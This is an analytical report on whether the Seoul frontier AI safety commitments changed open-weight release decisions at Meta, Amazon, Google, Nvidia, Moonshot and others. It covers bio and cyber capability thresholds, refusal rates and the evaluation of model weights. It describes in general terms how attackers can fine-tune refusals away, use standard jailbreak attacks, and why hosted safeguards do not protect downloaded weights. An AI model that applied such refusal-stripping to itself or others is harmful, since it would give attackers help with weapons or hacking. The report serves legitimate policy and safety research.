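None of the six companies is known to have published a test of whether these models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, though some may have run such tests privately. Zhipu did report that GLM-4.5 scored about 90% on a set of multiple-choice safety questions covering topics such as offensive language, bias, mental health and illegal activity. Those questions test whether the model can pick out the acceptable answer, so the score doesn't show how much the model could help someone make a pathogen.

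MiniMax offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. It published the weights of MiniMax-Text-01 about three weeks before it joined the Seoul commitments, and those of M1, a reasoning model built on Text-01, about four months after. Its approach to releasing weights did not visibly change. This is only a small piece of evidence against an effect, because MiniMax may have planned M1 before it signed.

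Zhipu became more open after signing. In 2024 it published the weights of smaller GLM-4 models but offered the best one only as a hosted service. It later let anyone download its flagship model, GLM-4.5. DeepSeek's success with open weights in early 2025 is a likely reason. The pledge could still have restrained Zhipu a little, but any effect was too weak to show.

Two of the companies had turned away from large models before they signed, though the change could be mistaken for caution. The Technology Innovation Institute released a 180-billion-parameter model in 2023 and nothing close to that size in the year after it signed, but it had launched the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2 eight days before the Seoul summit. 01.AI published several models in 2024 and then largely stopped competing to build large ones. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced that change in January 2025, a month before the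 company signed, and gave commercial reasons.

### Whether a threshold could have affected xAI or Mistral

xAI had already offered Grok 2 as a hosted model for a year when it released the weights on 23 August 2025. A year is a long delay, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, had given the reason in February: xAI would open-source each model once the next version was fully out. That policy protects the paid product. It also has a safety benefit, since a year-old model adds less to what is already available, but nobody needs a safety threshold to explain it.

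By then DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu had published stronger open models, so almost any threshold that accounts for what people can already download would have allowed Grok 2's release.

The final framework that xAI published three days earlier was also poorly suited to a weight release. Its main limit on biological and chemical misuse was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This measures how reliably the model refuses, so a model could meet the limit at release and fail it later, once someone had fine-tuned the refusals away. xAI tests its hosted models more widely. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published four weeks after the Grok 2 weights, reports tests of the model's potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use capabilities. xAI doesn't appear to have published anything comparable for Grok 2.

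Mistral had no published threshold that could have stopped either of its releases. If it had an unpublished one by December 2025, European law was more likely the reason than the Seoul commitments.

Mistral keeps some models private. In May 2025, when it had no framework, it launched Mistral Medium 3 as a hosted product without publishing the weights. If Mistral had published a framework that February, an outsider might easily have credited the framework for the decision.

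A common defence of companies without frameworks, that their models are too far behind the frontier to matter, was reasonable for a coding model with nine billion parameters but is less convincing for the large models of 2026. In the comparison that Amazon published with its own open-weight model in December, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 scored 69.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1, against 71.2 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. On a set of scientific computing tasks, though, GLM 5.3 scored 5.7 and Mistral Large 4 scored 3.1, against 67.9 for Astra.

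On general benchmarks, GLM 5.3 nearly matches a leading closed model at one kind of work and is far behind at another. These benchmarks can't show whether it would cross a threshold for biological or cyber risk. That would require direct testing, which a company has less reason to do if it hasn't set a threshold.

### Releases under a framework

Of the three companies with frameworks, Amazon has the clearest link to Seoul. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* presents the document as following from the company's endorsement of the commitments. It has three thresholds:

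- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model could enable a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

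Amazon's first two thresholds count only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research and tools. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold unless it has appropriate safeguards.

Amazon's most detailed public test under these rules was of a closed model, Nova Premier. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to release, based on automated benchmarks, experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and studies of how much the model improved people's performance. Amazon published the report in July 2025, more than two months after launching the model, so outsiders could not examine the result before the release.

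Amazon then released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and long autonomous tasks, on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon's cloud platform already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, notes that Ergo was the first that Amazon had built from scratch. Amazon's largest step towards open weights therefore came two and a half years after it signed the commitments.

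Amazon's framework requires an assessment of every release, so the launch implies that Ergo passed, but there is no result yet to compare with the thresholds. It is unclear how close Ergo came to any of them, or whether Amazon retrained the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A report like the one on Nova Premier may still follow.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. When Google released its Gemma 2 open models in June 2024, five weeks after signing the commitments, it reported that the largest one solved 34 of 76 relatively easy hacking challenges, one of 13 harder ones that Google had written, and none of 13 based on a professional training platform.

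Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025. It tested the model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found it to be low. Google said the model's better performance in science had prompted specific tests of whether people could use it to create harmful substances. Google reported that these results showed low risk, but did not say how far the model was from a critical capability level.

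Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters, and Google may have considered it too small and too far behind its Gemini models to fall under the framework. However, size is becoming a worse guide to capability. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has at most 31 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0*, a slightly smaller version scored 82.3% on a test of graduate-level science. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model, had scored 69.8% a year earlier. Much of the improvement comes from training models to reason at length before answering, but the resulting knowledge is no less useful to an attacker.

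Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also says these models have "frontier-level performance" among open models of their size and rival larger ones. Google would therefore have some difficulty arguing that the Seoul commitments, which apply only to frontier AI, don't cover these models.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026 and similarly calls it a "frontier-scale" language model (Nvidia, 2026). The model has 550 billion parameters, so its size is no reason to exempt it from the commitments.

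It is hard to tell what passing Nvidia's risk assessment would mean. Under its framework, Nvidia identifies a product's potential risks, applies controls, estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the initial risk. It then documents any trade-offs and stores the data in its model cards. This procedure can show that the controls helped, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable, because controls could make a dangerous model much safer and still leave it dangerous. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework and no conditions for halting deployment.

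### Whether the models could have failed

As with Llama 4, if a model was never going to cross the threshold, the company would have released it even without the framework, so the pass is no evidence that the framework affected the decision.

Suppose Amazon, Google and Nvidia had each been 98% sure, before testing, that their model would pass. The chance that at least one of the three models would fail is then about 6%. The threshold could have affected a release only in that case, and the company might still have released the model.

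The 98% seems about right for Gemma 2. Its hacking test could have produced a worrying result, since a stronger model could have solved the 13 hardest challenges, but Gemma 2 solved none of them. It is hard to choose a figure for Nemotron because Nvidia has no fixed limit for the model.

Ergo was almost certainly far below the threshold for AI research, which requires a model to replace human researchers entirely. In Amazon's comparison, it scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a test of machine-learning work, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 53.5.

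It is less clear whether Ergo comes near a serious threshold for cyberattacks or weapons. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, by 46.2 to 13.1 on a test of command-line work, a skill that hackers also need. OpenAI had treated a much older product, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology. Amazon built Ergo mainly for software work, and it may know little about biology. But a model this capable could plausibly come near a serious threshold, so its results are more informative than those of a small Gemma model.

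Even then, a failure is less likely because Amazon compares its model with what is already available, and by December 2026 people could get a lot of help elsewhere. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 38 on an independent index of general ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 47. If Kimi is also at least as useful to an attacker, Amazon could conclude that Ergo adds little, however dangerous both models are. The index doesn't measure usefulness to an attacker, so Amazon would need to compare the two models directly.

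Nvidia could make the same argument. Its technical report shows Nemotron 3 Ultra performing about as well as open models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. The argument would be even stronger six months later, because Nemotron scored 3.7 on the software test where Zhipu's newer model scored 69.5.

### Signs that a company altered a model to pass

A company can fix a model that does badly on a test, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data and retraining it, and still release it on schedule. Outsiders would see only that the released model passed its tests, even if the company fixed it because of its Seoul commitments.

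Amazon has described a process that could work like this. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies answer questions about how they manage AI risks, Amazon says it tests its Nova models, improves either the model or the test sets, and repeats the process. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds* (Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues) describes one version of this process, in which Amazon worked with the testing company Chatterbox Labs while the models were still in development. The paper warns that developers often lack suitable testing tools or put performance ahead of safety.

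So Amazon probably alters models in response to tests. But the known examples are about Nova, which Amazon hosts, and they concern general safety and security, such as whether a model gives harmful answers. In none of them did a model cross one of the three thresholds and then come back below it.

That matters because some of Nova's protection is outside the model. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes filters on requests and answers, which would not protect downloaded copies of Ergo. If Amazon applied the same standard to both, it should have had to build more protection into Ergo itself. Evidence that it did would be a good sign that the form of release influenced the model.

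Nvidia included safety among the tasks it used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with reasoning, programming and ease of use. Safety training is an ordinary part of building a chatbot, so it doesn't show that Nvidia was applying a risk threshold. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the data company Scale AI later went further, retraining Nemotron models to be safer in four areas using a list of risks that Nvidia and Microsoft had published in October. In one of its examples, an analyst works on an isolated government network, where the model has to recognise a dangerous request without an outside filter.

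Scale's work shows that Nvidia released Nemotron without changes that could have made it safer. Nvidia's own process evidently did not require those changes before release. This isn't evidence of negligence, since customers differ in what they want a model to refuse.

Google has loosened the licence terms for its Gemma models. Earlier versions came with a list of prohibited uses, and Google reserved the right to restrict people who broke the rules. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such list. Amazon, by contrast, attached an acceptable use policy to Ergo. Neither choice matters much for severe risks, but a company that had become more careful since signing would be unlikely to loosen its terms.

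### Effects that come before the test

The fairest objection to this evidence is that a framework can affect a model well before the release decision. Large models take months to train, and a company that knows its model will have to pass a test at the end can prepare from the start. It can filter the data, choose a smaller model or leave out a risky skill. The model then passes easily because of the framework.

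Larkspur, the invented company, could release a safer model because of its biology threshold without facing a difficult decision. Its engineers know about the threshold, so they leave virology papers out of the training data. The finished model scores well below the threshold, and Larkspur publishes the weights on the planned date. Without the threshold, it would have published a more dangerous model on the same day. Counting delays and cancellations would miss this change.

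Amazon's account of its own work makes this plausible. In the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*, Amazon staff describe a process that runs from the first stage of training through later training, evaluation and monitoring by outsiders. But they also trace it to the team behind Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which had developed its methods before the company began to build its own large models. If Amazon was already shaping its models for safety, it would probably have shaped Ergo to some extent without the Seoul commitments. The commitments could still have prompted the attention to weapons and cyberattacks, though Amazon, Google and Nvidia had all promised at the White House in 2023 to test for those risks.

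Google released open models before and after the summit, which allows a rough comparison. Its model card for the first Gemma, from February 2024, describes training data filters for child sexual abuse material, personal information and low-quality or unsafe content. The card for Gemma 3, published a year later, describes them in nearly the same words. Neither card lists a separate filter for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Google may have changed its filters without updating the description, but the public record contains no evidence that the threshold affected how it filtered training data.

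Shaping a model early doesn't guarantee a safer one, either, as OpenAI's apparently ineffective cut to the biology data for gpt-oss suggests.

Four kinds of record would support the reply:

1. A training plan from before the model existed that names the threshold as the reason for leaving something out.
2. Test results for an unfinished version that crossed the threshold, with a note of what the company changed.
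3. A second, smaller model trained without the change, to show that the change made a difference.
4. The company's rules for training data from before May 2024, to show that the practice was new.

The first three would show that the framework shaped the model. Only the fourth would start to connect the change with Seoul, and it would be most useful for Amazon, because Amazon says its framework came from the commitments.

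Some of this evidence may be easier to get from Nvidia. It publishes Nemotron's training data and methods as well as its weights, so researchers could search the data for hazardous material and compare it with what is freely available online. If a whole category of dangerous documents were missing, someone must have removed it. Researchers couldn't tell why from the data, but they could ask Nvidia about that category.

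No record of this kind is publicly known for Ergo, Gemma or Nemotron. Companies have less reason to hide such a record than to hide a cancelled release. A company that gave up some performance to make an open model safer could say so at launch, which would reassure customers and regulators without revealing an embarrassing delay. The lack of records is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against large, deliberate changes than against quiet cancellations. It is much weaker evidence against small changes, such as an engineer leaving out a doubtful dataset because a reviewer would ask about it later.

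## Meta's Muse Spark: weights withheld in April 2026, a later version released in October

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first leading language model since Llama 4, and kept the weights private. In a safety report published later, it rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and the head of its AI lab gave safety as the reason for keeping the model closed. No other signatory that usually releases weights is known to have reported a result above its own threshold and then offered the model only as a hosted service. Muse Spark is therefore the best candidate for a release decision that the Seoul commitments changed.

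In October, Meta released the weights of another version of the model. Any explanation of the April decision also has to fit that release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them private |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them private |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Released them |
| 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised to release them within weeks |
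| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Would not say |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Released them |

### What Meta found in April

Meta Superintelligence Labs developed Muse Spark. Meta created the unit in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Meta said the team had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026).

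The new model was also much better at dangerous biology than Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had published a year earlier. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, it scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 26.1% for Maverick and 41.6% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

A vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker, so these scores are hard to interpret. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a consultancy, on 44 tasks about "bottlenecks", the steps where someone attempting a chemical or biological attack would normally fail. Some tasks cover making or releasing an agent, and others cover planning and avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points.

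Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models that it did not name. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model reached the halfway mark.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological threats (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Operational execution (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

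Model C refused some tasks, and Meta left those out of that model's score. Model A, which was near the top of the open-weight models then available, did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks and matched it on the operational ones. Across all 44 tasks, Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 and Model A on 29.

This comparison is rough because a difference of one task means little, Meta had Model A grade all the answers, including its own, and the experts disagreed about what score would mean a model could help a real attacker. But it suggests that people could already download a model about as useful as Muse Spark for these purposes, except perhaps in chemistry.

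Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, though it did not conclude that the model would enable one. It rated the model "moderate or lower" in the other two areas it tested, cybersecurity and loss of control.

Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to deter people who keep trying, and monitored users' behaviour over time. Meta AI, the chatbot that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98% of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about biological weapons, and more than 90% under each of five standard attacks on its refusals. Meta's minimums were 80% and 40%, respectively. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and that it could offer the model in its own products.

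Meta writes that it built these safeguards in response to the high rating. That is good evidence that its framework affected the hosted product, but not that it affected any decision about releasing the weights.

### Why the lower rating need not hold for open weights

Most of the protection that brought the rating down, from the monitoring to the refusals, would not survive a download.

The 98% refusal rate is for the whole Meta AI system, including its filters and instructions, so it doesn't show how often the model alone would refuse. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed users would not have the weights. This was reasonable for a chatbot, but it means the "moderate or lower" rating applies only to a hosted model.

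Even the tests without safeguards may understate what an attacker could do with the weights. Meta ran the bottleneck tasks without web search or other tools and called the results a lower bound. It tested a version of the model with most but not all of the safety training left out, so it had to use specially written prompts to get round refusals. A well-funded attacker could retrain the model to be as helpful as possible, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

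Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon. It thought the risk might be similar but less relevant to a chatbot that outside software couldn't connect to. That reason for waiting doesn't apply to a model with open weights.

An open release of Muse Spark in April would therefore probably have carried a risk close to the rating without safeguards, which was high.

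### How the April framework treated open releases

Meta published a new version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The document lists its changes from the February 2025 version. The response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The change is smaller than it sounds, because under the old version staff already had to try to reduce a high risk to moderate, the level at which Meta could release the model. But Meta changed the wording just before launching a model it rated high risk, and probably had that model in mind. The refusal minimums that Muse Spark easily passed also come from the new version. Meta may have set them months earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so before seeing the scores.

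Meta's 2026 risk test was stricter than its 2025 test in one respect. In 2025, Meta compared a model's help with what people could get from existing resources, including other AI models. Under that test, Muse Spark could have stayed at moderate risk because of Model A. In 2026, a model counted as high risk if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defined as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can meet that definition even if a competitor's model would also meet it.

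The new version also has specific rules for open weights. Meta tests a hosted model's safeguards against people who try to trick the model through prompts, and for an open-weight release it must also consider attackers who continue the model's training. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it promises to train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. It also promises to update its safety report if it later releases the weights of a hosted model. In a post on launch day, Meta said that the same standards applied to open and closed models.

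Under its own framework, Meta could have released Muse Spark's weights in April only with safeguards that would withstand retraining, which developers don't yet have a reliable way to build. The framework was therefore probably enough to stop an open release, but it changed the decision only if Meta would otherwise have published the weights.

The April safety report offers little evidence that Meta abandoned an open release because of its threshold. It contains no test of a retrained model and no discussion of an open release that Meta considered and rejected. Meta chooses its tests according to how it plans to release a model, so the report is consistent with Meta having already decided on a closed launch. Alternatively, once the model had reached the high risk level without safeguards, Meta's staff may have thought it pointless to retrain it and confirm that an open version would fail.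 But if the threshold had led Meta to abandon an open release, Meta would have had good reason to say so in a report about how it applied the threshold, and it did not.

### Wang's explanation

Wang gave the safety explanation in May, in a podcast episode published five weeks after the launch, his first interview about the model (Core Memory, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, 2026). He said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open-sourcing. According to *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, SuanNi's written summary of the conversation, he said that the model had triggered safety checks on biology and chemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control, and that later decisions about opening models would depend on safety evaluations.

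Wang was well placed to know, because under the framework the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set a model's risk level and decide whether to deploy it. His explanation is also consistent with the chemical and biological result that Meta had published two weeks earlier.

The rest of the summary fits the April report less well. Meta had rated Muse Spark's cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower, and the model had failed all ten of the complete attacks on computer networks that Meta set it. The summary may have presented a list of the areas Meta checks as a list of the checks the model failed. Alternatively, Wang could have meant that an open version would have been riskier in all three areas, but the April report contains no test of that.

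Wang also had a reason to prefer this explanation. *Life After Llama*, an industry newsletter's account of the launch, reports that the closed release had worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama. They would be more receptive to hearing that the model was too dangerous to share than that Meta wanted to sell it.

His remark is still better evidence than anything Meta said about Behemoth, the Llama 4 model it never released, because this time a senior decision-maker gave a safety reason and a published test result partly supports it. But he gave that reason after the decision, and SuanNi's summary contains no reference to the Seoul commitments.

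### The earlier plan for a closed model

Meta was considering a closed model long before it had test results for Muse Spark. The leaders of its new lab were reportedly discussing one in July 2025, around the time work on Muse Spark began, and Bloomberg reported in December that Meta might sell access to such a model.

Meta's behaviour at the launch matched that plan. It offered selected customers a private API preview, which *Life After Llama* interpreted as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta's efficiency gains were another reason to withhold the weights. If it really could match its old model with a tenth of the computing power, publishing the new model's weights would have given competitors something valuable to study.

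Signing the Seoul commitments could have changed the release only if Meta had intended to publish Muse Spark's weights, and the evidence of that intention is the weakest part of the case that safety changed the decision. Meta's history suggests it might have intended to. It had published the weights of most of its leading models since 2023, and in July Fortune (2026) described it as originally committed to open-source models. Just before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to open-source versions of its new models, and when Muse Spark came out, Wang said Meta planned to open future versions. So Meta had not given up on open weights, but these plans don't show that it had scheduled an open release of the first Muse Spark and then cancelled it.

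Zuckerberg later gave a different reason for the gap in open releases. In August he wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This makes the gap sound like a side effect of reorganising the company. It doesn't contradict Wang, since a company can have several reasons for the same decision, but Zuckerberg didn't mention safety in that sentence.

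Safety and commercial strategy are hard to separate in April because both led to a closed launch. Meta's later releases are a better test.

### From the August pledge to the October release

On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It gave no such rating for Llama 4, so its framework had at least become a visible part of how it presents an open model. The release is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive, because Glimmer passed the safety test but was also small enough for Meta to give away without losing many customers.

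On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). But eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* describes the promise as applying to "a version of" Muse Spark, which would allow Meta to modify the model first.

Alongside these announcements, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words that proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argued that it was inherently problematic to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. A year earlier, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he had warned that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. His new argument doesn't rule out keeping a dangerous model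 private, but it makes an open release easier to justify because he treats closed AI as a danger too.

Ars Technica saw the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. Meta therefore now had a commercial reason to publish weights, four months after it apparently had one to keep them private.

Meta did not return to publishing the weights of all its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would release the weights. Constantin also pointed out that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not the most advanced models, so Meta would gain little legal relief by releasing version 1.3's weights. Meta also withheld the weights of another model, Muse Wonder.

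Meta released the weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after promising them. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. The announcement doesn't give a version number, but the file name of its title image refers to version 1.2.

Meta wrote that open weights raise their own considerations and that it had given Muse Spark Open "additional safety post-training for that reason". It had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its framework, and the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. For the April release, Meta published the full report 20 days after launch.

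The extra safety training may be more important than the decision to withhold the weights in April. Meta says it changed the model because it was going to publish the weights, and no other signatory has said this so directly about a release since Seoul. The training may also have delayed the October release, which Meta had promised within a few weeks but which took more than nine. Meta hasn't given a reason for the wait, and technical work, such as making the model run on desktop computers, could also have caused it.

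### What changed between April and October

Muse Spark was rated high risk without safeguards in April. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same risk ratings in June to Contemplating, a deep-reasoning version that uses several copies of the model together. But by October, Meta considered a later version safe enough for anyone to download.

The model probably did not become less capable. Meta was releasing a new version every month or two to catch up with its competitors, and it advertised Muse Spark Open for long and complex tasks. Meta could have removed dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, but the announcement mentions only post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond and what to refuse.

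Muse Spark Open probably refuses more reliably than the original model did on its own. But it lacks the filters and monitoring that protected Meta AI, and an attacker could train it to stop refusing, perhaps with the tuning tool that Meta recommends in the same announcement.

What the October pass shows therefore depends on which tests Meta ran. The April framework gave a refusal rate as its example of an acceptable result in biology, but it also required tests of a retrained model before an open release. If Meta retrained Muse Spark Open on dangerous subjects and it still fell short of high, the pass would be a serious result, comparable to OpenAI's for gpt-oss. If Meta tested only refusals, the pass would show little about the risk from a modified copy.

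Meta had also replaced its framework. It assessed Muse Spark 1.1 in July under the April version, but assessed Muse Spark Open under a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The thresholds that Muse Spark Open met may therefore differ from those that Muse Spark had exceeded. Meta may have kept the thresholds and changed little besides the framework's name. But if it loosened them between July and October, Muse Spark Open could have passed without being any safer than Muse Spark.

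Other open-weight models improved over the same period. They had trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, so by October they were probably about as capable as the best closed models of June. Meta could reasonably have concluded that publishing Muse Spark's weights would add less risk in October than in April. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable "US" open-weight model, which suggests that stronger Chinese ones were already available.

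However, Model A had already matched Muse Spark on most of the bottleneck tests in April, when Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk. If the availability of similar models did not lower the rating then, it should not have done so in October unless Meta had changed how it measured risk.

Commercial strategy explains the whole sequence more easily. In April, Muse Spark was Meta's best model, and the company wanted to sell access to it. By October, version 1.3 had replaced it, and Meta could publish an older version to win over developers while keeping the newest one for itself. xAI had done something similar with Grok 2. The Muse licence also has some commercial terms, which let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

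The order of events also suggests that the test didn't decide the release. Meta promised the weights in August but didn't announce until October that the model had met its thresholds. If the decision had depended on the test, Meta would more likely have waited for the result before making the promise. It might already have had encouraging results in August, but it didn't say so.

The commercial explanation calls for a little caution because it would have fitted almost any outcome. Meta could have had a business reason to close the model, open it, or do one after the other. The explanation is more convincing here because reports of a closed model came out before the launch, when nobody outside Meta knew how Muse Spark would do on a safety test. Meta's plan to open later versions was also public by April, so it may have intended from the start to sell access to the first version and publish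 a later one. That plan would also fit a safety motive, if Meta wanted the extra time to improve its safeguards.

The safety explanation can also account for both decisions. On this account, Meta withheld a dangerous model, spent six months improving its safeguards, tested it again and released it once it passed, as a framework is supposed to work. But this explanation requires safeguards that survive retraining, or some other reason why a model of this kind was no longer high risk. Meta's announcement describes no such safeguards and gives no other reason.

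### Whether the framework or the signature mattered

The table gives rough probabilities that Meta would have made each of the two decisions differently. The first column of figures assumes Meta had no framework, and the second assumes it had never signed the Seoul commitments.

| Decision | The framework mattered | Signing mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Muse Spark's weights in April | 20% | 2% |
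| Adding safety training before the October release | 50% | 5% |

The 20% estimate is higher than it would be for most closed launches because Meta published a result above its threshold and the person responsible for the decision gave safety as the reason. It is well below half because Meta seems to have been planning a closed model anyway. Someone who gives more weight to Meta's long record of open releases might estimate 35%.

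The October figure is higher because Meta linked the extra training to open weights and mentioned its framework in the next paragraph. But Meta had trained its Llama models to refuse harmful requests before it had a framework, and it would probably have given Muse Spark Open some safety training anyway. It is uncertain whether the framework led Meta to do more.

For both decisions, the figure for signing is based on an assumed 10% chance that, without Seoul, Meta would have had no rule that produced the same result. Seoul was the most likely reason for Meta's first framework in 2025, and the later versions developed from that one. By April 2026, however, California's Senate Bill 53 had for three months required large developers to have a framework, so Meta would have needed one even if it had never signed.

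The contents of the April framework also suggest that California law influenced it. Meta now counts a model as frontier AI if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, almost exactly the definition in Senate Bill 53. It added protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase also found in the law, and promised to give the authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, as the law requires. Meta had mentioned the Seoul commitments in the opening lines of its 2025 framework but left them out of the April 2026 version.

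Signing could still have mattered indirectly. The law lets companies choose their own thresholds, and Meta's first framework already covered chemical and biological weapons in some detail. If Meta had been writing its first framework in 2026, it might have chosen a threshold that Muse Spark would not have reached. But other leading developers also had thresholds for biological weapons by then, and Meta would have found it hard to justify a much weaker one.

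Better evidence could change the figures for the framework a good deal. A plan from before the safety tests that included a date for publishing Muse Spark's weights would raise the April figure most, because it would show that Meta had an open release to cancel. For October, the most useful evidence would be bottleneck scores for Muse Spark Open before and after the extra training, including scores for a copy that Meta had retrained as an attacker would. Neither would raise the figures for signing much. Raising those would require a record from inside Meta showing that its staff kept a threshold in 2026 because of the company's promise at Seoul, and would otherwise have dropped or weakened it.

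## Companies that did not sign

Meta, a signatory, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights on 15 October 2026. Eight days later the Beijing company Moonshot, which never signed the commitments, said it had also made its newest open model less dangerous before publishing it. If non-signatories withhold or alter weights about as readily as signatories do, signing explains less of the signatories' decisions.

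The Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are a useful comparison group because they have published the weights of powerful models but are not among the twenty companies that signed. Zhipu and MiniMax, which did sign, are a fairer match for these three than Meta or OpenAI because they work under the same Chinese laws. A third Chinese signatory, 01.AI, has largely stopped building large models.

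### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

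Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. The table combines Maier's figures with those in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

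| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score still rose by about 48 points from K3, instead of the roughly 57 it would have gained without the cuts, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Anyone can now download a model that is far better at this kind of hacking than the one Moonshot published in the summer.

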